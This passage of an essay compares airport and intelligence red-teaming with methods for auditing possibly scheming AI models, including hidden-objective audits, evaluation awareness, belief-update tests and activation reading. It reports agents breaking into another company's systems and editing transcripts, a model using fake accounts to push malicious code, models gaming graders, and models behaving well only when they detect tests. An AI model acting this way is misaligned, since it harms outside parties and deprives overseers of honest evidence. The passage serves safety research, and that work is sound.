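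An AI company faces a similar tradeoff. Withdrawing a model after one serious violation would severely penalize a schemer, but it would also take away a product that customers and the company's own staff rely on. The company might hesitate, especially if the evidence was ambiguous, and a schemer that expected this would be less deterred by the risk of getting caught.

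## Red cells in aviation security and intelligence

ARMOR calculated what an attacker would do, but security agencies can also have people play the attacker. A red cell, or red team, is a group told to think, plan or act as the adversary would. The mock attackers at nuclear plants are one example. Before the attacks of September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a team that smuggled fake bombs through airports. Just after the attacks, the CIA formed a unit that wrote memos imagining what Osama bin Laden might be thinking.

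### Fake bombs in cluttered bags

The FAA created its red team after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. The team had four to eight members at any time, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002). Airlines were then responsible for screening passengers and bags, and hired contractors to do it. FAA field offices tested the contractors under standard rules meant to be fair to the airlines. Field inspectors had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it, whereas the red team hid it among other things, as a terrorist would.

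Bogdan Dzakovic, who had been a red team leader since 1995, described the team's results to the national commission on the September 11 attacks (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). He said that in 1998 checkpoint tests at several US airports, the team's results were roughly the reverse of the field offices'. Where a field office reported that screeners caught 90 percent of test objects, the red team found that they caught about 10 percent. At another airport, the team got past a computerized door-access system about 85 percent of the time. These figures are his own, but the inspector general's investigators also found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

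The clearest numbers come from Frankfurt airport in 1996, where the team planned 60 tests of X-ray screening for checked bags. Screeners missed the first 13 fake bombs, so the FAA paused the tests to let the US airlines improve. A few months later the screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended the project, according to a letter to the president from the Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. If the screeners could catch 9 percent of such bombs, they would miss 31 in a row only about one time in 20.

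The weakness was real, but people disagreed about its cause. The inspector general's office blamed the machines, whose poor black-and-white images made it hard to pick out objects in a full suitcase. It said the FAA had expected bad results and wanted them as evidence that Congress should pay for better bomb detectors. In comments that the Office of Special Counsel summarized, Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators and criticized the newer machines as expensive and ineffective. The thirty-one misses fit either explanation, but Dzakovic said a second European airport did equally badly in 2000 and 2001 with the latest equipment, which gives his view some support. To settle the question, the FAA would have had to test changes to the machines and the operators separately.

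### What the FAA did with the results

The FAA sent airlines letters of correction and imposed some fines, but screening did not improve for long. Headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the faults. The field offices, which supervised the airports day to day, received summaries of the team's findings but usually not the letters to the airlines or the airlines' replies. The FAA also considered the findings unsuitable grounds for legal penalties, because the team had made its tests realistic by going beyond the standard criteria that the contractors knew.

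Managers rarely told the team what resulted from its work. After the Frankfurt tests, FAA staff trained screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and a regional manager pressed German officials to add layers of security. Nobody told the team about these steps, and Dzakovic later testified that no one had taken any action.

He also accused managers of suppressing the results to protect the airlines. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found no evidence of suppression, but it found poor coordination and a lack of proper operating procedures. The Office of Special Counsel concluded from the same findings that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the program. Many of the faults the team had reported were still there just after September 11.

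The dispute is partly about advance notice. In August 1999 the team's manager told it to warn local FAA staff before testing bomb-detection machines because, he said, testers kept arriving to find the machines out of service. Dzakovic said that both airports he tested after giving notice scored 100 percent, and that scores dropped again when he went back to arriving unannounced. The inspector general's investigators compared results from before and after August 1999 and found slightly more failures afterwards. These accounts could both be true, because Dzakovic had stopped giving notice. The later period therefore included both announced and unannounced tests, and comparing results by date would not show the effect of warnings.

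### Covert tests since 2001

Congress moved screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), but covert testers kept getting through. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on the results. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

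Two years earlier John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had described the testers to Congress as "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. A red team can be too skilled for its success to show much about ordinary attackers, but that doesn't explain the 2015 results. Roth, the DHS inspector general, told senators that his testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training" and that results were consistent across eight airports of different sizes (*Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, 2015). The TSA's internal tests had given similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

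In 2017 inspectors tested checkpoints again. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source familiar with the classified report who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. If both rates are right, screeners went from catching about one test item in 23 to one in five. The TSA had opened a training academy for officers in the meantime, which may have helped. But the public can't check whether the two rounds were equally hard, and the FAA's experience shows that the same screeners can score 90 percent or 10 percent depending on how the tester packs the bag.

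Warnings can also spoil a test. In 2009 the DHS inspector general reported that a TSA official had sent staff a message describing covert testers and their methods, including that they traveled as a couple and that the woman's identity card showed someone of a different race. A senior TSA manager who had not approved the message tried to recall it within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general, according to Defense Daily. A screener who had read it could have been alert for that couple and careless with everyone else. Similarly, an AI model with evaluation awareness could behave well only when it detects a test.

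The TSA, like the FAA before it, had trouble acting on test results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes a process that the TSA set up in 2015 to deal with system-wide weaknesses. The TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses it had found in covert tests. By September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work on them.

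A more recent case went wrong earlier in the process. In 2025 the DHS inspector general's office finished another round of covert tests, which raised the question of whether scanners could find threats hidden in shoes now that passengers could keep them on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the restriction also hid the finding from the people who could have acted on it. The secretary of homeland security told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general wrote in a memo of March 4, 2026, that he had received no evidence of this.

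### The CIA's Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet called Jami Miscik, the deputy director of intelligence, to his office around midnight on September 12, 2001. Miscik and two senior analysts formed the Red Cell the next morning. According to an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, Tenet's instructions were to tell him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Peter Clement, a former senior manager of CIA analysts, writes that the unit consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts. It began with terrorist threats, later covered most regions and subjects, and still existed when he wrote in 2021.

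Members of the CIA's Red Cell reread existing intelligence and put it together in new ways, rather than carrying out attacks. They wrote three-page memos with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave". They also used "what if" exercises and premortems, in which analysts suppose that a plan has already failed and work out why. The CIA marked the memos so that readers would not mistake them for its official judgment.

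Tenet chose people who were not experts on terrorism. In *Red Team*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview about his book, Micah Zenko explains that specialists know their subject in detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing it. The committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment gave nearly the opposite advice, that a red team must be immersed in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two had different aims. An outsider may notice an attack that the specialists had ruled out from habit, but judging whether al-Qa'ida would want to carry it out requires knowing al-Qa'ida well.

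Little is publicly known about the Red Cell's effect. Zenko says it has great appeal within the intelligence agencies. His interviewer, Richard Haass, who worked at the State Department when the unit began, doubted this, because officials can easily dismiss a memo that is labeled as deliberately contrary. Zenko agreed that readers had grown used to it. He added that a memo on a problem the White House isn't worried about will go unread, so the CIA tries to time the memos to the president's schedule. Philip Mudd, who was deputy director for analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, said he didn't object to the memos but would always ask what he was supposed to do with them.

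None of these people cites a decision changed by a memo or an attack predicted in one. The unit may still have been useful, since it could do its job by making other analysts check an assumption, which would leave little trace. But without such examples, its survival for two decades is weak evidence of its value. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, has had intelligence staff play the Islamic State. According to Zenko, commanders found the results not very useful and not much different from what they could read in *The Economist*.

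### Role-playing as a way to forecast

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether playing an opponent helps to predict what the opponent will do. His 2002 study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* used six real conflicts that had already been resolved, including a pay dispute between nurses and hospital managers. Participants read a short description of the parties and the situation, and had to pick the decision that ended the conflict from a list of possibilities.

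Green compared three methods of forecasting decisions in conflicts. The first group used only their judgment. The second group, 21 game theorists, could analyze the conflicts however they liked. The third group played the people in each conflict and acted it out together until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Whatever they decided counted as their forecast. The role-plays involved 933 people and produced 158 forecasts.

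| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 28% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| Role-playing | 64% |

Guessing would have been right a little over a quarter of the time, and unaided judgment was barely more accurate. The game theorists did somewhat better, and the role-players, who were mostly students, did much better than either group.

Acting out the conflict seems to be essential. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong told people to imagine themselves in each party's position and then predict the outcome, which is common advice for managers and generals. Across nine conflicts, students were right 33 percent of the time and a more expert group from a naval postgraduate school was right 31 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. Green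 and Armstrong argue that one person can't think through several rounds of action and reaction among people with different aims, but a group can act them out.

This is a reason to doubt memos like "The View from Usama's Cave" as forecasts, since their writers imagined an opponent without contending with one. But the Red Cell was supposed to widen the range of possibilities officials considered, and Green's participants didn't have to think of possibilities themselves because he gave them a list.

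The study has other limits. The 158 role-plays covered only six conflicts, so one unusual conflict could move the averages a good deal. Green wrote the descriptions knowing how each conflict had ended, and might have included the details that turned out to matter. The study also tested game theorists more than game theory, because a short verbal description doesn't supply the payoffs that a formal model needs, and the experts may have fallen back on judgment. ARMOR's designers had years to work on their payoffs with the airport police.

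Most of the conflicts also involved parties who meet and bargain. A student can feel some of a nurse's anger at a low offer and respond as a nurse might. Terrorists don't negotiate with checkpoint screeners, and a student may find it much harder to feel what a terrorist feels. Even at its best, the method picked the wrong outcome from a short list more than a third of the time.

### What a successful test leaves open

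The bioterrorism committee recommended red teaming to DHS as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they had overlooked about their opponents. But it warned in the National Academies chapter that red teaming "only reveals vulnerabilities" and doesn't directly help anyone choose between defenses. The Frankfurt results, for example, could justify either new machines or better operators.

A red team's success also doesn't indicate how likely an attack is, because the testers are paid to try. If they can beat a checkpoint 96 percent of the time, an attacker who tries may well succeed, but the tests don't measure how many people will try. For the same reason, a list of successful tests doesn't show which weaknesses matter most. GAO found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment and not from the agency's own assessment of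 threats, so it had little assurance that it was testing the most likely attacks.

A red cell's failures are even harder to interpret. A hundred failed attempts to get a fake bomb onto a plane don't prove that every attempt would fail, whereas a single success proves that there is a way through. This limitation matters more as the red cell becomes less like the adversary it plays.

### People standing in for an AI

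An AI company can hire people to attack its safeguards the way its own model might. In 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for weaknesses that a hostile model could use, and found several.

Such a tester shares some of the model's limits but not others. A person remembers what failed the day before, while a model that starts each task afresh may not. A person also knows it is an exercise, has a plan for the whole three weeks, and may understand the company's staff and habits better than a model does. But a model can read thousands of files in the time a person takes to read one. Many copies of it can also work at once, and one might leave signals in ordinary-looking text that another copy would notice but a person wouldn't.

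Successful attacks by human testers are useful to an AI company, which should close any gap they find, even if a current model could not exploit it. But a failed attack provides much less reassurance about an AI than it would about human attackers. The auditors who beat the TSA's checkpoints had the same physical abilities and kinds of luggage as a terrorist, whereas a person who fails to get past an AI monitor may have missed a route that a model would find obvious.

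Role-playing transfers even less well to scheming AI when it is used to forecast intent. Green's students could stand in for nurses because people share many reactions, such as resentment at an insult or reluctance to back down in front of colleagues. Nobody knows which of these a scheming model would share. Trying to imagine the model's goals relies on a method that Green and Armstrong found nearly useless even for predicting other people.

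The company could ask the model itself to play the schemer. That solves the problem of differing abilities, provided the model tries its best. But a model told to scheme takes its goal from the instruction, so its behavior shows what it can do but not what it would choose to do. If the model really is a schemer, it might also hold back, as it might in a mock attack on the company's safeguards.

### Building the adversary

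AI researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and then test whether colleagues can find it, whereas airport security officials couldn't create a real terrorist to practice on. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where those programs have faults that users wouldn't like.

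The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Next they trained the model to exploit some of these preferences. It then also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just how to exploit particular preferences. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim when questioned.

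Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three of them could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three identified the goal. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behavior, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that researchers can search by meaning. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not identify the goal. One team is too few to show that access made the difference, but the result is what one would expect if the model had learned to conceal the goal while its training data still contained evidence of it.

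This result is more encouraging than the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment, where investigators could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities. But the Anthropic teams knew that there was a goal to find and only had to work out what it was. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden goal, and investigators who look hard enough may convince themselves that they have found one.

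*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors among them, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviors when asked directly. An AI agent investigates them, so researchers can repeat the audit many times with different tools. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did little to help the agent, either because it didn't use them well or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

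The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had instilled and hidden the behavior. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples of it, and extra training against confessing made models even harder to catch. Similarly, the FAA's detection rates depended on whether the test bags were cluttered. A detection rate therefore reflects both the auditors' ability and how well the target was hidden, and nobody knows how well a model would hide a goal it had acquired by accident.

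The main weakness of built adversaries is that their makers choose the goal, instill it by a known method and usually give the model only one. A scheming model might have a goal that no one has thought to build, or several that conflict, and it might act on them only in circumstances the test doesn't include. The Anthropic model also had no long-term plan that the audit threatened. It had learned to deny its aim, but it was not trying to mislead these particular investigators. A schemer that expected to lose its goal if investigators found it might plant false leads.

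Built adversaries give researchers cases in which the right answer is known, which they otherwise lack. With 56 models, researchers can measure how often a method finds the hidden behavior, and if they mix in unaltered models, they can also measure how often it raises a false alarm. They can vary one thing at a time, which the FAA did not do at Frankfurt, and see whether a new tool helps investigators only with models trained on documents.

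The record will go out of date if later models are trained on it, because information about how the three successful teams worked could help those models recognize an audit. But keeping everything secret also causes problems, as the TSA case of 2025 showed, because a company's engineers need to read the findings to act on them.

An AI company should find it easier than the FAA did to check that its fixes work. The FAA's team seldom returned to an airport to see whether screeners had improved, because follow-up tests were generally not part of its mission. Because its monitor is software, an AI company can store every successful attack and rerun it after each change. Passing would show only that the old attacks no longer work, so the company would still need human or AI testers to invent new ones.

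## The 1976 Team B exercise on Soviet intentions

Human testers and specially trained models can show what an adversary could do, but they reveal much less about what a particular adversary wants. In 1976, US officials were arguing about what the Soviet Union wanted. As an experiment, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, gave a group of outsiders, which became known as Team B, the intelligence behind the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and asked them for a rival estimate of Soviet aims.

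Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. The team's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organizers deliberately picked members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The members had to determine whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied. They had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

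### Two readings of the same intelligence

The agencies worked mainly from satellite images and intercepted signals, which showed Soviet weapons in detail but gave little evidence of their purpose. According to Team B, the official analysts believed that repeated invasions had left the Soviet Union insecure, and that it wanted enough missiles to absorb an American attack and still strike back. They saw its leaders as cautious men who valued American goodwill and would have liked to spend more on civilian goods. In the analysts' view, these leaders would have welcomed nuclear superiority but thought it unrealistic. By 1975 the analysts conceded that the size of the Soviet buildup raised an "elusive question" about whether the leaders did think it unrealistic.

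Team B accused American analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, it argued, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B relied more on Soviet military writings, Russian history and the scale of the buildup. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and wanted superiority in every branch of the military.

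Earlier official estimates gave Team B some support. In 1964 the official analysts saw no reason to think that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American long-range missiles. By 1967 or 1968 they accepted that it might, but they didn't treat superiority as a serious possibility until 1974 and 1975. They had clearly been slow to anticipate the buildup. But this doesn't show that Soviet leaders had wanted superiority all along, since their aims could have grown with their arsenal.

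The two sides may have been closer on general aims than on nuclear war. An official paper summarized on the archive page *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023) lists several points they agreed on, including that Soviet goals were extensive and that Moscow did not want a permanent balance with the West. It also lists agreement that the Soviets had not accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safe because neither could survive a war.

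Team B saw Soviet caution as a realistic response to American strength and expected Soviet leaders to grow bolder as the balance shifted. It saw early signs of this in the Soviet threat to intervene in the Middle East in 1973 and in Soviet involvement in Angola. The theory could well have been right, since a patient aggressor would behave this way, but it was hard to test because aggressive behavior confirmed Soviet hostility while cautious behavior did not count against it.

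### The missing submarine detector

Team B's treatment of submarines had the same problem. The United States kept many of its nuclear missiles on submarines, which were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them. Official analysts wrote in 1975 that the Soviets had little potential to detect and track these submarines in the open ocean within ten years. They also acknowledged that the Soviet research program was large and that American knowledge of it had serious gaps.

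The Soviets had been working on submarine detection since the late 1950s. From the mid-1960s they put great effort into methods that did not rely on sound, such as looking for magnetic disturbances or a submarine's wake. Given this work, Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that American intelligence had not recognized.

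A numerical example shows the error in this reasoning. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviets have deployed a detector, and a 30 percent chance that American intelligence would miss it if they had. In 100 such situations, the Soviets would have a detector in 20, and the Americans would miss it in 6 of those. They would also see no detector in the 80 situations where none was deployed. Seeing no detector should therefore lower the analyst's estimate that one exists from 20 percent to 6 in 86, or about 7 percent.

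If the Soviets could hide a detector perfectly, finding none would leave the probability at 20 percent. Failing to find one can't make it more likely that one exists, unless analysts often report detectors that don't exist. Years of heavy spending were a reason to start with a higher probability, but the failure to find a detector was not a reason to raise it further.

Team B also made the better argument that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any confidence until neutral scientists had reviewed all the evidence, much of which the US Navy kept to itself. This argument would have justified making the official forecast less certain, but not suggesting that the detector was already in service.

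### What later evidence showed

The official forecast on submarine detection held up. Some Soviet attack submarines carried sensors meant to detect another submarine's wake, but no public evidence suggests the Soviet Union could ever reliably find American missile submarines across the open ocean. Team B also expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who later reviewed the record, concluded that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates had been wrong.

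The evidence about intentions is more mixed. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for a study the Pentagon commissioned. They concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the prospect of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. But they also found that the Soviet military had prepared to fight a nuclear war, which supported Team B's point that Soviet planners did not share the American theory of deterrence.

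Team B still has defenders. *From the Archives 5.1* (2025), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense research institute, credits the team with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and says that some of the faults Team B identified, such as mirror-imaging, still affect American assessments. The CIA's own reaction was less settled. Its *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) set out to decide whether colleagues should revere the report, discard it, or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

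The third description seems fair for the method. Mirror-imaging is a real error, and the official analysts had no good way to notice it in themselves. Having someone argue the pessimistic case was also reasonable. But no third team argued that the official view was too pessimistic, so the exercise was likely to push the estimates in only one direction. Analysts can also make a good case for almost any picture of a secretive government, so having a good case is a much lower standard than being probably right.

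### How governments judge intentions

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how governments make such judgments. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) covers three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration's views of it in the 1980s. In each case she compared what political leaders treated as evidence with what intelligence analysts did.

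She tested three indicators that theorists expect governments to use. The first is military capability, such as a rapid increase in tanks or missiles. The second is military doctrine, or how the armed forces plan to fight. The third is behavior, especially actions that a state with other intentions would be reluctant to take, such as withdrawing from occupied territory or accepting a treaty that limits its own weapons.

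Neither group used these indicators as the theories predicted. Leaders paid most attention to information that was vivid to them personally, including their own impressions of foreign leaders, and interpreted it in light of their existing beliefs. After his first meeting with Adolf Hitler, Neville Chamberlain thought Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims were changing. Intelligence analysts relied mainly on military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure.

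This supports part of Team B's diagnosis, since the team also complained that analysts concentrated on weapons because they could count them. But it doesn't support replacing the counts with a general theory of the opponent, which is closer to what the leaders did. Chamberlain was badly wrong and Reagan was largely right, though they used much the same kind of evidence. Three cases involving two Western governments can't establish which method is usually more accurate.

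A fixed theory can also lead analysts to underestimate an opponent. In 1973 Israel had several reports that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes the assumption that kept Israeli intelligence from believing them. The assumption, known as the "conceptzia", was that Egypt would not go to war until it controlled the air, and that Syria would not fight without an ally. Both countries attacked on October 6. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, later treated the assumption as central to the failure.

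Team B had treated missing evidence as a possible sign of danger, whereas the Israelis explained away the evidence of danger they had. An analyst who gives war a 1 percent chance and then sees preparations that are ten times as likely before a war as in peacetime should raise the chance to about 9 percent, which is enough to justify precautions. But an analyst who is certain war is impossible will stay certain, however many reports arrive.

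### When good behavior is evidence

These calculations use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Applied to intent, it is:

odds of hostility after E = odds before E × P(E | hostile) / P(E | benign)

Here E is the evidence, P(E | hostile) is the probability that a hostile actor would produce it, and P(E | benign) is the probability that a benign one would. Good behavior is evidence of good intent only to the extent that a hostile actor would have been less likely to behave that way.

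Suppose an analyst thinks a rival state is equally likely to be hostile or benign, and the state then complies with an arms treaty for a year. A benign state would comply 90 percent of the time. If a hostile state would comply only 30 percent of the time, the probability that the state is hostile falls from 50 to 25 percent. If a hostile state would wait patiently and also comply 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 50 percent.

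A scheming AI resembles the patient state. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is a schemer, and the model then passes a thousand safety tests. An honest model would pass them all, and so would a schemer that can recognize tests. A schemer that can't would almost certainly fail at least one. How far the company should lower its estimate therefore depends on how likely a schemer is to recognize tests.

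| Share of schemers that would pass every test | Chance that the model is a schemer after it passes |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| All | 10% |

A million more tests of the same kind would barely change these numbers, because once the careless schemers have failed, such tests can't separate the careful ones from honest models. The company has to find a test in which careful schemers and honest models would behave differently.

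### Tests that a model can recognize

Recent models often suspect they are in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. A model may consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so the 96 percent can't be used as the share in the table. But given that figure, a company can no longer assume the share is small.

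Asking the model, or reading what it writes, won't reliably settle the matter. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the policy research institute IAPS, reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The previous model identified 72 percent of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

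Researchers have also shown that a model's awareness of being tested can change the results. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers then partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

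The zero therefore measured something other than alignment. The 8 percent isn't a clean measurement either, because the researchers only partly suppressed the awareness and may have disturbed other parts of the model's thinking. However, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. Effects in both directions are harder to explain as a side effect of tampering with the model.

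Companies don't always report how much test awareness affects a model's behavior. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is reasonable, because under Bayes' rule the size of the effect matters more than how often the model notices a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That possibility weakens any safety argument that relies on not having found misalignment.

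### Changing what a model believes

One way to make a test informative is to change what the model believes and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this method to test whether models care about what their developers want or about what their grader rewards. The grader normally rewards what the developers want, so both kinds of model behave identically, and good behavior doesn't show which kind a model is.

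The researchers separated the two by inventing worlds in which the grader and the developers disagreed. For each party's preference in a world, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as internal memos, news articles and training manuals. The researchers then trained one copy of the model under study on documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the developers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

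They could have put the same information in the model's instructions, but a capable model might have recognized the test. In one of their examples, gpt-5.5 interpreted a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer.

They also found that describing only one party's preference didn't work. A model that learned one party's preference often generalized it to the others, so a change in behavior didn't show whose preference the model was trying to satisfy. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity.

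To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. They started with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that a model had no other reason to prefer one option.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The shift toward the grader, described earlier, is an average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

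The clearest experiment made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership preferred honesty. When the researchers reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. A model following the leadership's preferences would have broken the promise more often in the second case. For an earlier version, the rates were much closer, at 40 and 24 percent.

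This is much stronger evidence than a good score on an honesty test. In the second world, the late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time, which would have counted in its favor on an ordinary test. Only the comparison shows that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

The experiment doesn't show that o3 was scheming. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or may use it to protect another goal, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The versions they tested were not products, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. The method also requires researchers to guess what the model cares about. They can write documents about graders because they already suspect that graders matter, but they can't write documents about a goal that nobody has thought of.

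### Reading a model's internal activity

Team B could judge Soviet intentions only from Soviet writings and actions, since nobody could look inside the leaders' minds. An AI company can record all of its model's internal activity, but the record consists of long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to translate a language model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes a piece of the activity in writing, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

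Graves describes a case that bears more directly on intent. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. Its visible answer alone might not have revealed this, and few counterintelligence officers have had such evidence about a person.

But a readable translation can still be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly rewards truthful descriptions, if at all, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A passing thought about detection also isn't a lasting goal, just as a Soviet war plan wasn't a decision to go to war. And the descriptions may miss anything a model represents that the translator can't put into words.

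Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, so his team at Anthropic now concentrates on tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

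Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their thinking silently, their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what they intend. Internal readings could provide the missing evidence, but developers may make them unreliable too if they train models to produce innocent-looking readings.

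### Investigating a model after an incident

Unlike a staged test, a serious incident gives investigators a real action to explain. METR's July 2026 proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, outlines the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, the access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings.

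An incident at OpenAI the same month shows why access matters. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post that quotes their report, says the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not run it either.

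The investigators also found that the agents had made small changes to about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators could therefore no longer repeat the events under different conditions, and had to infer the agents' intentions from records the agents had edited. Their position was closer to Team B's than to that of Højmark and colleagues.

Investigators had better access after the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July, during which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test. In the worst case, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute and Anthropic each investigated the model's behavior.

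Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the dispute is over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Like the two sides in 1976, they drew different conclusions about intent from similar evidence, but unlike those sides, they could rerun the newer models with test awareness suppressed. If the bad behavior returned, awareness would be the likelier explanation.

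### What an AI analyst has to work with

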